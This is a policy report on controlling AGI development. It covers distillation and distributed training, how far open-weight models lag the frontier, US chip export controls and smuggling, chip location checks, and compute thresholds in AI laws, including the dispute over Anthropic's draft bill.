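Developers who want to catch up can use distillation as a shortcut, training a smaller model to imitate a strong model's answers to a large number of questions. This can take fairly little data. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, takes around 4 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic has accused MiniMax and two other Chinese developers of distilling its model Claude, from which MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens.

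A distilled model loses much of the original's ability if it is too small. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Ho adds that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, and that teaching a model to reason in many settings still requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the necessary compute severalfold but probably can't make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power.

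A follower can also save on experiments, though in practice the saving seems limited. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to finding out what worked, so Epoch AI suggests that a competitor who learned the answer could reproduce the results for a fraction of the cost. But Ho reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

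Both shortcuts require somebody else to have built a frontier model first. A frontier company can make distillation harder by keeping its best model to itself or offering it only to selected customers.

### Training across several sites

Distributed training would make a project harder to detect without making it much cheaper. Normally, thousands of chips process different examples and combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. They exchange so much data that developers usually put them close together. In one form of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging adjustments. This requires far less communication, so the sites can be far apart.

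Barnett considers distributed training one of the main ways someone could train a dangerous model on small clusters that no inspector monitors. Frontier companies and smaller groups are both publishing research on how to do it efficiently. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by lowering the size at which monitoring begins, though a lower threshold would mean inspecting many more people. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but a skilled operator might disguise them.

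A training run split across many sites still needs a large total amount of computing. If 100 sites hold 100 chips each, somebody still has to acquire 10,000 chips. The project might avoid detection by satellite, but it would still have to hide the purchases. This would be a serious obstacle for a private group and a smaller one for a government that already owns the chips.

### How far open-weight models trail

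Users of an open-weight model don't have to train it and, as Barnett notes, can run it on a cluster of only a few GPUs. But they have to wait until an open-weight model has a given frontier capability, so the length of that wait matters.

The shortest recent estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the best open-weight models on 3 December and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched them. The leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka adds that the closed developers may have reached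 the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026 on its combined index of many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so public tests probably understate the lag.

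The lag in hacking ability matters more to a regulator than the average. For Epoch in October 2026, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on such tasks, GLM-5.3, performed at the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months that July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

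Open-weight models may not be further behind on hacking than on other tasks. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and a newer one, from February 2026, on hacking.

These lags measure how soon outsiders can use a capability, which is much sooner than they could train a model with it themselves. Amazon and Moonshot are well-funded companies, not small groups working in a garage. The lag also depends on what a few companies decide to publish. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 Ho thought the company seemed to be backing away from them, although it still planned to release open versions eventually. If such companies stopped publishing, the lag could become much longer, and a government that wanted them to stop could easily identify which ones to persuade.

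### Being first and arriving later

The first developer to reach a new capability can't copy it from anyone and, under current methods, needs an industrial quantity of chips. A government that monitors large computing sites therefore has a fair chance of knowing which developers could get there first. This could change if someone found a far more efficient way to build AI, the sort of conceptual breakthrough that Sotala and Yampolskiy described. Barnett considers this speculative but lists it among the developments that could make controlling training useless.

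A capability is much harder to control once someone has it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another state that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models rather than contain them afterwards.

How much a delay is worth depends on the danger. If the first AGI could rapidly improve itself and leave every competitor behind, as some early writers feared, a cheap imitation two years later would hardly matter. Regulators would need to control the first project, and its size would make that easier. But a model doesn't have to be the best to help someone break into computers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks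 before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Against a threat like this, control over the largest data centres gives defenders perhaps half a year to use the closed models first and fix the flaws they find.

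## Did chip production turn out to be a point of control?

Chip production did turn out to be a point of control for the most advanced chips. A handful of companies make them, nearly all in the United States or friendly countries, and since October 2022 the American government has used this concentration to keep many of these chips out of China. Smugglers get around the controls, and the government has loosened them several times. It is also doubtful whether the controls make AGI less dangerous, because they restrict China's supply while American companies buy as many chips as they can.

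### Two early proposals to restrict hardware

Like McGinnis, Anthony Berglas thought nobody could police programming. Once AI was close, he wrote, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish building it. But making faster chips takes large investments, very precise machinery and teams with many specialities. He therefore proposed a moratorium on faster computers. His precedent was controls on nuclear fuel, because a group that has enough plutonium can make a bomb fairly easily, but making the plutonium is much harder.

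According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, Berglas also proposed reducing the power of new processors and destroying existing ones, because he expected computers to match the human brain very soon. They note in a footnote, without giving a reason, that he later stopped believing anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI.

Gwern Branwen wrote *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), a longer argument than Berglas's, before he came across Berglas's. Moore's law is the tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Gwern was mainly interested in brain emulation, or copying a human brain into software. The estimates he used ran from 10^18 to 10^43 operations per second, depending on how much detail the copy needed, so emulation would probably have to wait for faster computers. An AGI that programmers wrote from scratch might need far less computing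 power, if they found efficient algorithms. Slower chips would therefore delay emulation more than AGI and make it more likely that AGI came first.

Gwern asked only whether slowing chip progress was feasible. He did not offer it as a plan for stopping AGI or recommend it for any other purpose. More expensive processors would hurt poor countries, and slower growth leads to deaths. He said that anyone who wanted to slow chip progress would need a very solid case, which he could not make.

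His main evidence was how few companies made chips. Fewer than 14 accounted for most of the world's production. Twenty manufacturers could make chips with features of 130 nanometres, an old standard, but only five could make them at 20 to 22. A chip factory, or fab, cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, and the Taiwanese company TSMC was building one for more than $9 billion in 2012. Some in the industry called this trend Moore's second law and said costs doubled every three or four years. But one research firm that Gwern quotes estimated in 2003 that a fab cost about $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s.

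Gwern thought economies of scale would prevent production from moving to many small fabs if governments regulated the big ones. Manufacturers make a product better and more cheaply as they make more of it, so a company that scattered its production would end up with worse chips at higher prices. That would itself slow progress, which was the regulator's aim.

He also didn't think anyone could hide a competitive fab. One used 55 to 65 megawatts of electricity, and some have 40 miles of pipe for ultrapure water. Drug makers stay hidden because their methods are old and simple, and people can make methamphetamine in a bathroom. Fabs are also fragile. In December 2010, a power interruption of about 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba memory plant cut the plant's output for the quarter by 20% and the world's output of that kind of memory by 7.5%.

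Gwern concluded that terrorists could not do lasting damage to the chip industry but that a state or coalition of states could control it, since every leading fab appeared to be in an allied country within reach of American forces. He drew some encouragement from nuclear weapons, which only about eight countries had acquired, although many people had expected them to spread everywhere. But he was almost certain that no government would ever bomb a fab to delay AGI. The United States had declined to attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to stop it from building a bomb, even though that danger was much clearer than the danger from AGI. He also thought China was very unlikely to join an agreement, because its government depended on economic growth and distrusted international rules.

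Gwern has revised the essay since 2012, so it isn't purely a record of what he believed then. The current version cites cost estimates from 2017 and mentions a power cut that hit Toshiba's memory production in June 2019.

### What his readers objected to

Readers who discussed the essay online criticized its politics more than its engineering. One asked how governments that had done so badly on carbon emissions would coordinate against better chips. This reader argued that a country that outlawed them would give other countries an advantage, and that anybody who needed computing power would be tempted to smuggle them in. Another reader thought nuclear weapons were a bad comparison, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their bombs and so gave them a strong reason to enforce it, whereas each country that helped to end Moore's law would lose by doing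 so.

Gwern replied that staying competitive in chipmaking was harder than building a bomb, because a country has to keep improving on the world's best designs. He asked how many decades China would need without any foreign suppliers.

One reader expected wealthy customers to pay ten times as much for electronics if they had to, and therefore did not think expensive fabs would stop progress. Gwern doubted this, noting that the most expensive Intel processor he could find cost about $1,050. AI companies now pay tens of thousands of dollars for a single chip, so the reader judged demand better than Gwern did. These prices also suggest that a tax on chips would do little to slow the largest developers, but a limit on the number they could buy might slow them a lot.

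The critics were right that no worldwide agreement would follow. But the United States did not need one, because it wanted to keep chips from a rival while keeping its own. Gwern's critic described the nuclear treaty as letting the countries that have the technology keep it and deny it to others. US policy looks more like that than like Gwern's own scheme.

In their early survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed hardware limits under relinquishment, which they rejected because no society had permanently given up such a general technology. That is a fair objection to Berglas's moratorium, but it doesn't apply to a rule about who may buy a chip, which doesn't require anyone to give up the technology.

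### How an AI chip reaches its user

The supply chain has several chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can control the later stages. The chain begins with design, and Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI. AMD, Google and Amazon design others. None of the four owns a factory that can make these chips.

Chip designers send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC makes most of the world's leading chips, mainly in Taiwan, and Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives. The foundry builds up each chip in dozens of layers on a disc of silicon, using a lithography machine to print each layer's pattern with light. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, and the finest require extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. In these machines, a laser hits tiny drops of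 molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and the hot tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Each machine costs more than $150 million. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China.

An AI processor also needs memory that can feed it data quickly enough. To provide this, manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stacks beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this high-bandwidth memory.

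Server makers then build the finished chips into computers for data centres. Many developers rent these computers from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Chinese companies can do the same, so a rule that stops chips at the border may not stop Chinese developers from using the chips.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard account of why regulators would want to work through this supply chain. They compare computing power with the other things an AI developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, and ascribe four properties to it:

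- **It is detectable.** A developer can't easily hide a large training run.
- **It is excludable.** A government can physically prevent someone from getting a chip, but it can hardly keep people from using an algorithm once somebody has published it.
- **It is quantifiable.** Officials can count chips, look up how fast they run, and work out how much computation a set of them can do.
- **It has a concentrated supply chain.** A few companies dominate the important stages, so a government has few firms to deal with.

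Gwern had made the argument from concentration and much of the argument from detectability, but he applied them to chip factories. Counting computing operations was of little use to him because nobody in 2012 could say how many it would take to train an AGI.

Sastry and colleagues accept that all four properties weaken as fewer chips are needed. They also warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and they want regulators to leave small-scale computing alone.

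### American export controls since 2022

The rules of October 2022 required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. They also restricted the sale of advanced chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping Chinese companies make advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands, which have the other major equipment makers, added their own restrictions in 2023.

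Nvidia responded by designing chips that stayed under the limits. It cut the data rate of its best chips from 600 gigabytes a second or more to 400, and sold them in China as the A800 and the H800. They did arithmetic about as fast as the originals. In October 2023 the US government dropped the data rate from its test, which brought both chips under the ban. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does arithmetic at about 15% of the speed of the H100 but has plenty of fast memory, so it is poor for training models but quite good for running them.

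By then officials were also worried about chips that reached China through other countries. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the "diffusion rule", which sorted the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could have as many advanced chips as they liked, China and other adversaries could have none, and most other countries would get a quota. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply with it.

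Policy towards China then changed repeatedly. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. Officials trying to keep chips out of China for security reasons would be unlikely to want a share of the sales, so the government evidently had other aims as well.

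In November 2026 Congress released information about the Commerce Department's approval of Nvidia and AMD sales to China, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered that Nvidia's older chips needed no further restrictions. Many in Congress disagreed, and lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

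Three of them are now likely to become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed, Senator Tim Scott, gave it on 3 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out their main provisions:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. The bill also addresses Chinese companies that use chips in foreign data centres remotely.
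- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips that leave the United States.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making equipment by foreign companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would get 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

None of this is law yet. Congress dropped a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Beijing denounced the three new measures in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

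ASML shows why allies hesitate, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators have already softened the servicing rules, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned from doing so. An 18-month limit on Blackwell sales is also short compared with the years China would need to build its own complete supply chain.

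### Smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Federal investigators are looking into whether dealers illegally rerouted chips, and the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms, according to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026).

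Smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a country that can import them legally, then ship them on. American prosecutors announced a case in December 2025 in which a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

The number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, Grunewald and Fist put the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 chips might be enough to train a frontier model if one developer got all of them. But smuggled chips probably go to many buyers, who also have trouble getting repairs and technical support.

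This doesn't refute Gwern's claim that nobody could build a competitive fab unnoticed. A fab takes years to build and stays in one place, while a server fits in a crate and is easier to smuggle. H100s are also interchangeable, so a smuggler can sell them to anyone. Governments have much more control over who makes advanced chips than over where each chip ends up.

### What China makes for itself

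China's leading foundry, SMIC, has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine patterns with older equipment by exposing the same layer several times. This takes more steps and spoils more chips. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, estimated that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 that year.

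Huawei had also got round the controls at the foundry. TSMC made many processors for a Chinese customer that appeared unconnected with Huawei, and stopped in 2024 after one turned up in a Huawei product. A 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington research group, put the total at more than two million. The control failed at the stage where supply is most concentrated, because the foundry did not know who its customer was. But a failure there is easier to correct than one among hundreds of server dealers, since only one company had to change how it checked orders.

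China was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022. Gwern discussed the subsidies in 2012 and quoted a 2003 American paper that warned of them. He also mentioned that the architect of a Chinese processor expected to catch up with Intel in about 20 years, around 2031. So American controls can't be the only reason China wants its own supply chain, though they have given Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy from it.

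### DeepSeek and the gap in computing power

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the best American ones, and many commentators took it as proof that export controls had failed. DeepSeek said in its technical report that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to roughly $5.6 million, excluding research, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips.

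Training V3 also took little computation. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3 took at least thirty times as much.

But Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit under the 2022 limits, and it was legal to sell in China until late 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence that officials drew the first limits badly than that controls can't work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, and that money had never been the problem.

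The United States leads China by much more in total computing power than in the performance of its best models. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The database covered only a minority of the world's total, and Chinese owners may have been more secretive, so the true gap could be smaller. In December 2026 China's best open-weight model was about three months behind the American frontier.

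Chinese developers may have stayed close to the frontier despite the controls because they can distil American models, rent chips abroad, and use published research to avoid expensive mistakes. A shortage of chips also hurts them in ways that benchmarks don't measure, by leaving them less capacity to run experiments and serve customers. The short lag shows that the controls have not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier. But nobody can observe how far China would have got without the controls, so the lag doesn't prove that they achieved nothing.

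Recent sales figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China and is telling investors to expect no revenue there, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its last quarter. Some of that decline reflects Beijing's own wish for Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

### Checking where a chip is

An export licence relies on a promise about who will use a chip, and officials have had few ways to check this after delivery. Checking the chip's location would help. The maker gives each chip a secret digital key, and a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message. The chip signs the message with its key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time, which limits how far away the chip can be.

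Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server after five milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 1,500 kilometres, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could never pass as one in Singapore. Real networks are slower than light in empty space, and a chip on a poor connection may look further away than it is. This imprecision doesn't matter much for export controls, because an official only needs to know which country the chip is in.

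A determined smuggler might extract the key and put it in another device, or never connect the chip to the internet. If a chip didn't respond, officials would at least know to ask about it, whereas at present they often don't know that a chip is missing. A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rents it from a data centre in Malaysia, the check will correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia.

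Nvidia has already moved partway towards tracking. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Such software is cheaper than new hardware, but a machine's owner can usually tamper with it more easily than with a key inside the chip.

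*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), another study from the Center for a New American Security, goes further. It suggests that a chip could require a digital licence that its owner must renew regularly, so that a smuggled chip would eventually stop working at full speed. Security would have to be very good, since anyone who stole the power to issue or cancel licences could shut down data centres around the world.

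Buyers may also refuse such chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained hidden ways to track it or turn it off. Nvidia denied that it did. If foreign customers come to believe that American chips can send back information about them, a competitor selling chips without this feature will gain. Nobody else can currently supply comparable chips in large numbers, so this risk will grow as Chinese production improves.

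### Does slowing a rival make AGI safer?

The main argument that export controls reduce the risk from AGI is that they could give democracies time for safety work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that if democracies had a clear lead as very powerful AI approached, they could use part of it to learn to understand their models before going further. Without a lead, a company that paused for safety work would expect a Chinese developer to overtake it. Anthropic benefits when its Chinese rivals have fewer chips, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

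How much the lead helps safety depends on how long it is and what companies do with it. Three months is not long for a research programme with no agreed end point. Export controls also don't require an American company to use any of its lead for safety, and each company has American competitors who could overtake it.

Export controls may not delay the first AGI at all. When manufacturers are already making as many advanced chips as they can, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to another customer, often an American one. The total number of chips stays the same, but the companies closest to AGI get more of them. Gwern and Berglas had instead considered a limit on how good anyone's chips could be.

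Controls could also make later cooperation harder. China has less reason to agree to joint limits with a country that is trying to hold it back. If it builds a complete supply chain, the United States and its allies will no longer be able to restrict the world's chips by themselves. Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway, so the allies might as well use their advantage while it lasts. Both arguments can be true. The important question is how much the controls have sped up China's progress, which nobody has measured well.

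The controls look more useful against dangers that come from widespread access. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and once a company publishes one, criminals can run it. If Chinese developers have fewer chips, they may reach a dangerous capability later, which gives everyone else more time to prepare. The benefit is smaller if those developers can get the same capability by distilling an American model.

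A government that wanted to slow AGI itself would have to limit its own companies too. The American government has the means to do this for chips on its own territory, through the same chip makers, sales records and location checks, and American developers would be easier to inspect than smugglers abroad. But since 2022 it has used its control of the supply chain almost entirely against other countries.

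## Can a law say which AI systems it covers?

A government that wants to restrict AGI has to tell people which programs the restriction covers. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought no government could do this. They knew of no rule "sufficiently clear to be enshrined in government policy" for separating narrow AI from "proto-AGI".

Goertzel and Pitt were building an AGI system, OpenCog, so they had an interest in the answer. They also knew first-hand how hard it was to separate AGI from narrow AI, because OpenCog's learning modules worked as narrow AI too. They believed that AGI was different in kind, but could not turn the difference into a rigorous test. It was unclear, for example, how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before the government banned it. A dozen AGI experts had recently held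 a workshop largely to devise such tests, but they reached no definite conclusion and recommended a looser judgement that combined results from several settings.

A government also could not ban narrow AI just to be safe. Search engines, share trading and military logistics already depended on it, and nobody could stop a programmer at a hedge fund from replacing an approved statistical formula with machine-learning code. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that governments had slowed nuclear power, but that technology was clearly defined and belonged to a single industry, and people thought its economic benefits were fairly modest.

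Since 2023 most regulators have used compute thresholds, which don't require anyone to judge how intelligent a model is. The hedge fund's program and the cleaning robot of 2012 fall far below these thresholds, so they would be excluded regardless of their intelligence.

### How to count training compute

The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

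The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward step, the computer multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations. It then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the layers. At each layer, it calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the error. It also calculates the effect of a small change in the layer's input, which it needs for the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward step, so the backward step adds four operations.

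Take the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the usual American one, 10^26.

The formula is approximate. It leaves out some of the computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N has to be the number in use. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so counting them all would overstate its training compute eighteenfold.

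An official can check the result against the hardware. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s for this model. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format Meta used, so at full speed the chips would have done about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Chips never run at full speed throughout a training run, and 3.8 × 10^25 is about 35% of that maximum, which is plausible. A law needs to specify that it counts operations actually performed, because Llama 3.1 would be over the American threshold if the law counted what the chips could have done.

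### The numbers in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because officials feared that a much smaller model could help someone design a pathogen. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a month before Grok-3 passed the 10^26 threshold.

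The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains. The law presumes that a model above the threshold belongs in this category, but the developer can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or reach, and can change the threshold without a new law.

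Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations but reserves the heavier duties for companies with large revenues. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

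State laws also differ in whom they bind. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that SB 53 and RAISE bind only developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have bound auditors and companies that supply computing power.

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would replace the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. It combines a compute threshold with two tiers of company size, based on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months.

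| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | Other tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Capacity of computing clusters | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Commission can add models for capability or reach | In force |
| California SB 1047, final version | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
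| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, under the agreement with the governor | Signed December 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | 10^26 | Large tier: revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. Very large tier: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Before Congress |
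| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | 10^25 | | Leaked October 2026 |

These laws still partly face the problem Goertzel and Pitt raised. To count as a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act, a model must also be a "foundation model", trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Whether a model is general enough to meet that definition is a judgement a lawyer could dispute. But the dispute would arise only for the few models above 10^26 operations, and most of those are chatbots or coding assistants whose makers advertise how much they can do. A company that used that much compute on a model for predicting the weather would have a real case for exemption.

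How exact a definition has to be also depends on what the law imposes. Goertzel and Pitt had a ban in mind. If a law bans everything above a line, each harmless system it covers is a serious loss, and people will fight over the wording. Covering a few harmless models does much less harm if the law only requires the developer to publish a report.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it was too weak. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, objected that it covered too many companies.

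Sacks asked on X whether 10^25 FLOPs was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft as it stood would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later argued, on 30 November, that rich companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the draft's threshold.

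Sacks is right that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier, since Llama 3.1 passed it in 2024. It is also within a startup's reach. At the cost per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3, a run of that size would cost about $17 million, before experiments and salaries. His phrase "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to defend, because *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 worldwide by the end of 2028, and many will come from the same few companies.

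The number could be much larger if the law also counted companies that adapt somebody else's model. Many startups take an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for their own purpose. Under the FRONTIER Act, the total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". One could read this to mean that a startup must count all of the original training compute, and so becomes a frontier developer after a little fine-tuning. The spending tests would exempt it from the heavier duties, but the lowest tier has no spending test. The European Commission addressed this problem in its July 2025 guidelines, under which a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

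A law could also meet Sacks's objection by adding a revenue or spending test and leaving the compute threshold at 10^25. Whether the threshold should move depends on its purpose. 10^25 is too low for watching the companies that will reach new capabilities first. But if the purpose is to find models that could help someone do serious damage, it matters less that better models exist. For example, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier when Epoch AI reported that it had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks.

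### The case for a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the main defence of thresholds that year, argued that training compute was the best single measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can usually do more harm. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so a regulator can learn about a model before it exists. Outsiders can check the figure without seeing the weights or the training data. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold mostly affects organisations that can afford lawyers and safety tests.

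But Heim and Koessler wanted the compute threshold to work only as an initial filter, not to decide what a developer must do about a model's risks. Officials would then assess the model itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains the reasoning in more detail, distinguishing compute thresholds from capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, and from risk thresholds, which depend on how likely it is to cause harm and how much. It argues that capability is already an imperfect guide to risk and compute is a less direct one, so nobody should use compute for a high-stakes decision such as whether a company may release a model.

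When a filter catches a harmless model, the later examination can correct the mistake, at some burden to the developer, but a dangerous model that the filter misses is not examined. A regulator who takes the filter argument seriously should therefore prefer a low threshold with light duties, roughly the reverse of what Sacks wanted. American legislators have mostly chosen a high threshold, and their critics worry about the models below it.

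### Capable models below the line

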